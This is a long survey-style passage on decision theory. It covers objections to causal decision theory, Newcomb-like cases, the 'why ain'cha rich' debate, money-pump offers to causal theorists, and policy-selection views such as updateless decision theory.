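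Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her, her death −100 and leaving things as they are 0. As long as she is sure that she won't press, she puts the chance that she is a psychopath at 1%. CDT values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it favours pressing. EDT values pressing at −100, because if she presses, she is a psychopath and will die. Most people think she should not press the button.

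Deliberation only partly solves the problem. If c is her credence that she is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 110c. As she leans towards pressing, c rises and the value of pressing falls. It reaches zero when c is 1/11, which happens when she is about 8% confident that she will press. Pressing and refraining are then tied, and if Joyce's answer in Death in Damascus also applies here, she may press, although pressing is certain to kill her.

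Egan's other case, the murder lesion, is a variation on the smoking lesion. Mary is thinking about shooting a rival. Hitting him would make her life much better, but missing would make it much worse because he would retaliate. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes people both to attempt murder and to miss, and most people who shoot have it. She currently believes that she probably lacks the lesion and would hit him, so CDT favours shooting. If she does shoot, however, she probably has the lesion and will probably miss. The smoking lesion is easy for CDT because smoking is pleasant whether or not the smoker has the lesion. Mary's case is harder because shooting is worth doing only if she lacks the lesion, so evidence about the lesion bears on which act is better.

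The tickle defence can help CDT here, as it helped EDT in the smoking lesion, if the lesion works through a desire that Mary can notice before she chooses. The button case is harder to handle this way because Egan ties the evidence to the act itself. Pressing would prove that the agent is a psychopath, whatever she had noticed about herself beforehand.

Egan thinks CDT fails to capture the idea that made it attractive, that people should do what they expect to have the best results. CDT evaluates an act using the agent's initial views about what would cause what, even when doing it would give her good reason to abandon those views.

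Some philosophers reply that the intuitions behind these cases are mistaken. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too, so they add nothing to the existing arguments against it. Two-boxers who refuse to press the button therefore need to explain why they ignore what one-boxing would indicate about the opaque box but not what pressing would indicate about themselves. They can answer that learning that the opaque box is full would not change which act is better, whereas learning that one is a psychopath would. A causal theorist can consistently hold that evidence matters only when it bears on which act is better, but it is difficult to turn this idea into a theory.

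### Attempts to repair the theory

Jeffrey's requirement of *ratifiability*, proposed as an amendment to EDT, also has a causal version. An act is ratifiable if no other option has a higher causal expected utility, calculated with the credences the agent would have if she were sure of choosing that act. Pressing the button is not ratifiable, because an agent who was sure of pressing would be sure that it would kill her. Refraining is not ratifiable either, because an agent who was sure of refraining would value pressing at 8.9. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. The requirement therefore gives no guidance in these cases unless the agent can choose some mixture of the acts. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) concludes from a version of Death in Damascus that an act can be rational without being ratifiable.

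In other cases the requirement is too permissive. In one of Fusco's examples, an agent can stay in Hoboken, New Jersey, or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the agent would go. Both acts are ratifiable, because an agent who is sure of ending up in one town expects money there and none in the other.

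Deliberational CDT, the family of theories that grew out of Skyrms's model, does choose between them, but its choice depends, strangely, on the agent's initial credence. If she starts out 25% confident of going to Secaucus, CDT values going at 0.25 × $15 = $3.75 and staying at 0.75 × $10 = $7.50. She becomes ever surer of staying and collects $10. To end up with $15, she would have had to start out more than 40% confident of going. Fusco's own version of CDT keeps ratifiability but drops Skyrms's requirement that each step of deliberation look like an improvement. It permits the agent to go to Secaucus but doesn't require her to, while EDT recommends going because $15 is more than $10.

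A more direct repair is Dorothy Edgington's conditional CDT, in which the agent asks what an act would cause, given that she performs it. Given that she presses the button, pressing would kill her, so she refrains. But given that she presses, the probability that pressing *would* kill her is the probability that it *does*, which is the weight that EDT uses. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that the two theories coincide. If so, conditional CDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help someone who wants to refrain from pressing but still take both boxes.

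Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory does both. For each state, it sets a benchmark, such as the average value of the available acts in that state. It then scores each act by how far above or below the benchmark it falls, and weights these scores by the probability of each state given the act. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the average and one-boxing $500 below it, whether or not the opaque box is full, so one-boxing scores lower however strongly the choice correlates with the prediction. In the psychopath button, pressing scores −50, since a psychopath who presses gets −100 when the average is −50. Refraining scores about −4.5. The theory also favours staying in Damascus, by a margin of 1.

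Options nobody would take cause trouble for this averaging method. If we add a second button that does nothing to ordinary people but gives a psychopath a fate worth −1,000, the average for psychopaths drops to about −367. Pressing the original button then scores about +267, while refraining scores about +0.4. Adding an option that is never better than refraining has therefore made it rational, by this method, to press a deadly button. A defender could leave such options out of the average, but would then need a principled rule about which options count.

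J. Dmitri Gallow develops the idea that evidence should matter only when it bears on the comparison between acts. He distinguishes the news that the world is already good in ways the agent can't affect from the news that an act is well placed to improve things, and argues that only the second should count in the act's favor. When there are two acts, the agent works out how much better each would do than the other, given that she chooses it, and takes the one with the higher figure. She therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem and does not press the psychopath button.

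With three acts, pairwise comparisons like these can form a cycle. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $10 in box C if she foresees that the agent will take box A, in A if she foresees B, and in B if she foresees C. Taking A beats taking B, because both boxes are empty if she foresees A, and the money is in A if she foresees B. By the same reasoning, B beats C and C beats A. The proposal therefore needs a further rule for combining the comparisons, which can't rank the acts on their own.

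One can also start from EDT and modify it. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for whether the correlations EDT relies on would mislead the agent. Where they would, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent replaces her conditional credences with fictional ones that are the same for every act, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. This meets Egan's demand for a theory that gets both kinds of case right, but the test must then serve the purpose for which causal theorists wanted a notion of cause.

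### Betting on the past and on the laws

A different group of cases targets CDT's assumption that an agent can hold fixed everything outside her control. Under determinism the state of the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Ahmed built a bet on this. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice of two bets:

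| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

An agent must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world caused her to take Bet 2. She can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, so CDT favours Bet 1. But she can work out before choosing that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and win $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true.

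A two-boxer might say, largely correctly, that this is Newcomb's problem again, with the past in place of the predictor. But two-boxers facing an ordinary, fallible predictor can hope that the forecast was wrong and that they will leave with $1,001,000. Suzie cannot hope to win $10, because that would require her to take Bet 1 when the past had caused her to take Bet 2.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns the problem into a dilemma with two questions. The first is whether someone who is confident that a deterministic theory is true, and who cares only about speaking the truth, must answer yes when asked whether it is true. The second is whether she must take both boxes when doing so causally dominates. A causal theorist would like to say yes to both. In Fusco's presentation, the agent answers each question by raising her hand or keeping it down. Let D be the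 deterministic theory, and let H be the proposition that the distant past was such that, according to D, she raises her hand.

| | Raises her hand | Keeps it down |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $k if D is true | $k if D is false |
| Second bet | $m if H is true | $m if H is true, plus $t either way |

Confidence in D seems to favour raising her hand in the first bet. The second bet is a Newcomb problem in which keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. Elga proves that no combination of credences and a way of supposing the acts can support both choices for every size of prize.

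The proof depends on two facts: if D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she doesn't. So if one supposes that she raises it, D can be true only where H is, which makes H at least as probable as D. If one supposes that she keeps it down, H can be true only where D is false, which makes H no more probable than the falsity of D. If D is 95% probable under both suppositions, then H is at least 95% probable if she raises her hand and at most 5% probable if she doesn't. Since the second bet pays $m if H is true, raising her hand, which is in effect taking one box, is better there as well whenever m is much larger than t.

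*Decision-making under determinism* attributes the problem to CDT's requirement that the agent hold fixed both the past and the laws, since she controls neither. Together they entail what she will do, so to suppose that she does something else, she has to give up one of them. On the standard account of such suppositions, the past stays the same and the laws would have been slightly different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that CDT then favours betting against Newtonian physics, however confident the agent is that it is true, but attributes this to the account of supposition. It proposes either allowing impossible worlds, where she keeps her hand down although the past and the laws entail that she raises it, or describing the decision problem with rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation.

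According to Fusco, Joyce responds that if D is true, the agent does not really have a decision to make, because one of her apparent options is impossible. She should therefore consider only the possibility that D is false. This restores consistency, but it means that in Elga's first bet she bets against a theory she firmly believes.

Fusco tries to keep both verdicts Elga wants. Elga's proof shows that no agent can justify them with the same credences *at the time of acting*. Fusco argues that an agent may start with the same credences in both problems and end with different ones, because the prizes affect what she expects to do and hence what she thinks D predicts. Fusco illustrates this with a second New Jersey case. A wealthier predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that the agent would stay in Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. An agent who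 starts out 75% confident that she will stay does so in the earlier case, if she follows Skyrms, and takes the bus in this one. If she faces both offers at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem in which neither act dominates.

The New Jersey cases do show that the same starting point can lead to different choices, but they differ from Elga's first bet in an important way, because an agent who defies the forecast in the $10-or-$15 case gets nothing. Suppose an agent is sure that she will raise her hand and 95% sure of D, so that H has a probability of at least 95%. Fusco grants that the agent cannot influence H, and that D and H cannot both hold on the supposition that she keeps her hand down. Under that supposition, H therefore keeps its probability and D is false wherever H is true, so betting against D has at least a 95% chance of winning. The same reasoning applies whatever she expects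 to do. Betting against D is always at least as good as betting on it, and strictly better if, as Elga assumes, the remaining combinations of D and H all have some probability. Deliberation therefore cannot make raising her hand ratifiable. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but it is hard to see how CDT can evaluate the first bet without an answer.

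### Knowing how a coin will land

A related problem concerns Lewis's view that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should normally adopt it as her credence. He made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, meaning direct information about how a chance process turns out, such as a reliable crystal ball's prediction. Price (2011) argues in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that this exception conflicts with Lewis's support for CDT.

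Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails. By the chances alone, it is worth −$2.50. A seer who has never been wrong reports that the coin will land heads if the agent bets. If the report may override the chances, the agent should bet and expect to win $10. But betting has no influence on the coin, so an agent who follows the report treats her own act as evidence of how the coin will land, as EDT recommends. Price calls evidence that overrides the chances inadmissible, and he regards Newcomb problems as a special case in which such evidence is conditional on what the agent does.

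Price's remedy is to change what counts as causation. On his view, it is part of the meaning of "cause" that an agent's beliefs about causes guide her credences about what will happen given each of her acts. If she really has such evidence about the coin, then causation is strange in that case, and CDT and EDT recommend the same act. The proposal favours one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in realistic ones. Causal theorists are likely to object that it secures their agreement by redefining their central term. Price expects this objection and tries to answer it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow denies that foreknowledge creates any new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the supposed problems are not problems at all, some are problems for theories of supposition, and the others are old problems for CDT in a new form.

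## Does it matter that one-boxers end up richer?

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two agents who face Newcomb's problem once a month for years. Eva follows EDT and Casey follows CDT. They forget each round before the next, so they always believe they are choosing only once. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eva makes $900,000 a month on average and Casey makes $101,000. Both want only money, so Eva seems to have the better theory.

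### The argument step by step

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes their version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
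4. CDT therefore recommends the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. The word "foreseeably" matters because success alone is poor evidence of good judgement. A lottery winner may have been foolish to buy the ticket, since nobody could have known it would win. But Casey knows before she chooses that people who take both boxes usually leave with only $1,000.

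A causal theorist can accept the first two steps, which follow from the description of the problem. She denies that a lower average return among the people who take an option makes that option worse. Defining rational choice as the choice with the highest expected return would not help the argument because, as Wells points out, the expected return here is the average conditional on the act, which is EDT's own formula. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: Eva gets richer than Casey, and the best explanation is that she chooses more rationally.

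### Better choices or better boxes?

Causal theorists have another explanation for why Eva ends up richer, which is that she usually has a million dollars in front of her and Casey usually does not. Casey takes all the money there is every month, while Eva leaves $1,000 behind. Gibbard and Harper gave this explanation in 1978, and Lewis and Joyce later endorsed it. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, quote Lewis's remark that "riches were reserved for the irrational".

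Wells supports this explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes and knows it, always takes one box, while the green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but only because of eye colour, and obviously should have taken the extra $1,000 too. Wells thinks the same is true of Eva, because if the predictor works from a brain scan, her good fortune comes from a property her brain had before she chose.

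One-boxers can reply that the two cases differ. Once someone knows the colour of Blue's eyes, Blue's choice gives them no further evidence about the opaque box, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. Eva does not know what the scan showed, and her choice is her best evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the predictor fills the boxes according to what an agent will decide, however she reaches that decision, so two-boxers end up poorer whether or not they are rational.

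*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a dialogue. The one-boxer claims that she makes her own opportunities by taking one box. The two-boxer replies that the predictor could forecast every round before the first one began, and then nothing the players did would change how much money was in the boxes. The one-boxer concedes that she does not literally make her opportunities, but she still wants evidence that she has good ones. She also accepts that finishing richer doesn't always show that someone chose rationally. In another game, Fred could see $100 in one cup and $10 in a second, and took only the $100. He still finished richer than she did, because her first cup was empty. She doesn't think this shows that Fred was rational, since he faced a different choice.

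Both sides therefore agree that some comparisons are unfair but disagree about which. The friend who knows what is in the boxes always advises taking both, and by that standard Casey never makes a mistake. A one-boxer instead compares people who would follow the friend's advice with people who would ignore it, and the second group is much richer.

For a causal theorist, Eva's opportunities include everything she cannot influence, so she had better ones than Casey. An evidential theorist replies that the two had the same information and the same options, and so faced the same choice. Each standard for comparing opportunities presupposes the theory it supports. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that neither side has given the other a reason to concede, and note that two-boxers have their own taunt, "why ain't you richer?" The stalemate is worse for the one-boxer, because she offered the argument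 as a refutation of two-boxing.

### Comparing theories at equal opportunity

Wells does not think wealth is irrelevant. He thinks it is evidence of rationality when everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed, and he describes a case of this kind in which followers of EDT do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor forecasts which she will do and then sets a light:

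| | Predictor expects her to take it for free | Predictor expects her to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | On or off at random |
| Bill in the box | On or off at random | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. If Eva sees that the light is on and buys the box, it certainly holds the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill, and she gains $2,667 on average. If she sees that the light is off, she loses $3,667 on average by buying the box and certainly loses $4,000 by taking it for free. She would therefore buy the box whatever she saw. She knows in advance that this would cost her $2,000 on average, so she pays the fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a month on average. Casey looks at the light,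 takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 a month.

According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that Eva and Casey are not in equivalent positions when they decide whether to pay the fee, because Eva expects to use EDT at the next stage and Casey CDT. Weatherson replies that they also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, where Eva expects a full box and Casey an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT fails too. Another defence of EDT is that Eva does badly only because she cannot bind herself to take the box for free. But, as Wells points out, Casey cannot bind herself either, and she does well. Ahmed and Price rejected Arntzenius's earlier case against EDT as subtly incoherent, and Wells agrees that it fails.

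Weatherson's own case does not depend on what the agent expects to do later. She sees how a fair coin lands and then announces "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin, but is extremely good at predicting her strategy, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
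| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone announces "up". On tails, EDT favours "down", which pays 44 because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails. If the demon foresaw "up" in both cases, it would have to guess at random, and "up" on tails would pay only 34 on average. A follower of EDT therefore gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" both times, which pays 127 on average.

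Most of that difference comes from the payoff of 400. If that payoff were below 60, EDT would have the higher average, even though the payoff is irrelevant to what to do on tails, the only point where the theories disagree. Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, one can find cases where each outperforms the other, so he denies that defenders of EDT can use average returns as an argument against CDT.

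### An offer that anyone may refuse

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a stronger objection to CDT, a case in which its followers choose to lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer knows all this and cannot randomize in a way the seller can't foresee.

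Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3. Buying therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so EDT recommends refusing.

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities for what the seller has already predicted. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted a refusal. A box is full unless she predicted that the buyer would buy it:

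P(box 1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. Buying the corresponding box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box whatever the buyer believes about the prediction. Once she has bought a box, she thinks it is 75% likely to be empty and wishes she had bought the other.

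A friend who could see inside the boxes would always advise the agent to buy one, since at least one is always full, but the friend would not always name the same box. In Newcomb's problem the friend would always advise taking both boxes, so the agent can follow the advice without hearing it. Here she has to guess which box the friend would name, and the seller has probably predicted her guess.

The two-boxer's answer about better boxes doesn't excuse this loss. Casey could say that she did as well as she could, because $1,000 was all the money there was, but the buyer could have kept her dollar by refusing, whatever the seller had predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that merely rewarding a rival theory's followers, as with alphabetical decision theory, does not make people give up money they could have kept. Their case also has some practical importance, since anyone who can predict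 followers of CDT has an incentive to make them this offer.

A version of the old dispute remains, however. A seller who predicts a refusal fills both boxes, so someone who refuses has probably turned down two full ones. Given her refusal, each box is at least 75% likely to be full and is worth, on average, at least $1.25 more than its price. A causal theorist can still ask her why she isn't richer, but can't offer her better advice, because people who buy lose money on average.

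Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets buyers pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. Buyers who know they will follow CDT on Tuesday expect to lose $0.25, so they pay, although they could avoid any loss by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The problem seems to lie in what the buyers would do on Tuesday, since someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

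### Replies open to the causal theorist

The seller must be able to predict followers of CDT, but only slightly better than chance. At 60% accuracy she could put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, buying one of them would still have an expected profit of at least $0.125, while the seller would gain $0.10 on average. People are also fairly predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer could protect herself by tossing a coin to choose, but a seller who saw her toss it could empty both boxes, and CDT would then advise against tossing it.

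A causal theorist might say instead that decision theories are not meant for such strange cases. This reply is awkward because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages.

She might also accept the Dutch book, on the grounds that an agent's perspective changes over time. Before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, and afterwards it recommends two-boxing. This makes sense because the agent loses her influence over the boxes in between. The buyer loses no comparable influence between Monday and Tuesday. She just stops treating Tuesday's purchase as something to predict and starts treating it as something to choose. This reply also doesn't explain the loss from the single offer.

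The remaining option is to change the theory. Requiring a choice to be ratifiable does not help, because buying either box is unratifiable and so is refusing. If the buyer followed the plan she would have committed to on Monday, she would save the $0.20, but she would still buy a box if she had only one decision to make.

A more promising change lets her use several probability distributions and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Under one distribution box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 probably is, so both purchases look bad and she buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every distribution, so she still takes both boxes.

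Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The offer is a serious problem for the usual formula, which relies on a single set of probabilities and ignores what the act indicates about the boxes. But a causal theorist can replace that formula and still take both boxes, so the offer is not a good argument for one-boxing.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed designed another case to answer the complaint that one-boxers could have done better by taking both boxes. As Neal describes it, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

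| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. Once the agent has made her first choice, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5 and betting "wrong" is worth −$5, so CDT recommends betting "right" whatever she did first. But taking one box and betting "right" always pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" always pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". An agent who follows CDT at each stage takes both boxes and bets "right", a pair of choices that CDT would never recommend as a plan. EDT also leads to a dominated pair, since its followers take one box and bet "right". Ahmed argues that "you could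 have done better" applies to both theories, so it cannot favour CDT.

Neal replies that nobody could stage this game by ordinary means. Suppose a participant decides on both stages together and so considers only the two plans that include betting "wrong". Taking one box guarantees her $75. If p is her probability that the predictor forecast one box, taking both has an expected value of 175p − 25(1 − p) = 200p − 25 dollars, which is more than $75 only if p is above 1/2. As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards one plan shifts p in a way that makes the other look better.

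Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between the two options until a hidden timer runs out. Her final choice depends on the exact moment of her last press, so it is effectively random and independent of the forecast. The two plans are equally good only when p is 1/2, and a forecast independent of her choice would then be right only half the time, but the game requires an accuracy above 75%. Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could achieve this, and that CDT would then recommend, as EDT does, taking one box and betting "right".

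This argument works only if participants plan both stages together. Someone who expects to bet "right" whatever she does first has no obvious reason to waver. If she thinks the predictor probably forecast that she would take one box, she leans towards taking one, which makes her more confident of that forecast. Neal doubts that careful people would let their first impressions decide the matter, but he does not pursue the point.

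The rock-paper-scissors record also gives some reason to doubt that wavering people are unpredictable, although that program could learn from a player's earlier moves. Even if Neal is right about what is feasible, the case may still be coherent. If it is, a defender of CDT has to explain why CDT gives different advice about the stages than about the plan.

### What "performs better" can mean

In the original Newcomb's problem, with R at 0.9, the expected winnings depend both on the act and on whose situation one considers:

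| | Opaque box full 90% of the time, as for one-boxers | Opaque box full 10% of the time, as for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Ahmed and Price compare $900,000 with $101,000, the average returns of people who actually make each choice. Causal theorists compare the two figures within a column, which are the returns from different acts in the same situation. Sjölander's measure, the average result if everyone adopted a theory, is different again. The three standards give the following verdicts:

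| Standard | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | The seller's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return of those who choose the act | One box | Abstain | Refuse |
| Return in the same situation | Both boxes | Smoke | Buy a full box |
| Return if everyone adopted the theory | One box, if the predictor can detect the theory | Smoke | Refuse |

The third standard gives the answers that some people want, which are to smoke and to take one box. But it measures how good a theory would be for people to have, and Weatherson's game suggests that this can depend on payoffs that are irrelevant to the choice being made.

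The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue finally settles on a version of the second standard, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates, not the wealth she ends up with. One way to measure the wealth she creates is to compare each act with the alternative in the situation she can expect, given her choice. On this measure, a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem does $1,000 worse every time than she would have by two-boxing. In the seller's offer, someone who buys does $0.25 worse on average than she would have by refusing, while someone who refuses does at least $1.25 worse than she would have by buying. Buying is therefore the better choice by this standard, even though people who keep buying will steadily lose money and people who refuse will not.

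## Should an agent keep to the policy it would have chosen in advance?

An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, even though she would have paid beforehand to commit herself to taking only one. Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that she should do what she would have committed herself to do, even if she never made that commitment.

An agent who uses *policy selection* lists her possible policies, works out how good each one looked before she observed anything, and picks the best. She then performs the act that this policy assigns to what she has seen. An agent who applies EDT or CDT in the usual way first updates her beliefs on what she has seen and then compares acts. The difference rarely matters, because the best policy is normally to respond to evidence in the ordinary way. It matters when someone else has already reacted to what the agent *would* do on seeing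 a certain thing.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit David Gauthier with advocating in 1994 that agents choose whole policies. Simon Burgess explained in 2004 that CDT recommends paying for the chance to commit. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to the one Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had published in 2009. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) combines policy selection with a second idea, that the agent chooses for every instance of its decision procedure at once. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but they need separate defences.

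### Choosing before observing

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. If she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. The expected losses of the two policies are:

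Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Keep the money: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees both boxes full takes both, because she knows that this pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. But an agent with that policy rarely sees the large box full. If the predictor is 99% accurate and every agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, the policy of taking only the large box when it is full has an expected value of $990,010, and the policy of taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

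Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that many people would pay the driver yet take both transparent boxes. They suspect that people treat the cases differently because dying in the desert is vivid, or because betraying a rescuer seems immoral. If the moral explanation is right, the hitchhiker case is weaker evidence for policy selection than it first seems, since people may only be saying that the hitchhiker should keep her promise. The transparent-box case involves no promise, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the most common view there is that the agent should take both boxes.

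Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to *Timeline of decision theory*, tests the idea more severely. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails and she is asking for the money. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and refusing was worth nothing. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that CDT and EDT refuse to pay at this point, although both would have favoured agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

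The hitchhiker who pays has at least received her life in return. The agent who pays here gets nothing and knows that she never will, because the reward belongs to an outcome that didn't happen. *Another attempt to explain UDT* defends paying on the ground that her decision affects a heads world and a tails world of equal weight, and that seeing tails does not remove the heads world from the calculation. Someone who cares only about what will actually happen has no reason to grant that. (Replacing the coin with an unknown mathematical fact brings further difficulties, since the "other world" is then impossible.)

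### Choosing for every instance

Policy selection makes no difference when the agent observes nothing, because each policy is then just an act. Soares and Fallenstein describe a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two identical, deterministic programs that can't communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A program that follows CDT treats its opponent's act as fixed. If p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the program defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Alternatively, the program can take into account that identical programs with identical inputs must give identical outputs. It then compares the payoff it would get if *this procedure* returned "cooperate", which is 2, with the payoff if it returned "defect", which is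 1. It therefore cooperates, even though it gives no weight to its copy's payoff.

Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce all defend defecting even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a program reasoning this way compares its options in scenarios that cannot occur, where one copy cooperates and the other defects. They add that the copy need not be exact. Against an opponent that matches the program's choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

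EDT also cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates. Unlike the second idea, it counts every correlation, including those that have nothing to do with anyone running or modelling the agent's procedure, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion.

The two ideas can be combined in four ways. Suppose that two programs, built separately from the same design, play the copy dilemma. Suppose also that in counterfactual mugging, the agent evaluates policies from a time before the predictor studied her.

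| How the agent chooses | Copy dilemma | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updates first and chooses only its own act (CDT) | Defect | Refuse |
| Updates first, chooses for every instance | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Picks a policy first, only for itself | Defect | Pay |
| Picks a policy first, for every instance (UDT) | Cooperate | Pay |

### Updateless and functional decision theory

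Dai set out his theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though he did not yet call it updateless. He asks the reader to imagine being a program that has access to its own source code, S, and must choose an output, Y. Its input is a string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. In the version now known as UDT 1.0, the program considers each possible Y. It supposes that S returns Y on input X and calculates the expected utility with the probabilities it had before it received X. The program uses X to identify which question it is answering, but not to rule out any worlds. Because the supposition is about S, it applies wherever S runs on X, including inside a predictor.

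UDT 1.0 chooses an output for each input separately, which causes problems when the right output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose that one copy of a program receives the number 1 and another receives 2. Each must output A or B, and both receive $10 if their letters differ. The copy that receives 1 compares the results of outputting A and B on that input, finds no reason to prefer either, and breaks the tie by a fixed rule, perhaps alphabetical order. The copy that receives 2 does the same, so both output A and get nothing.

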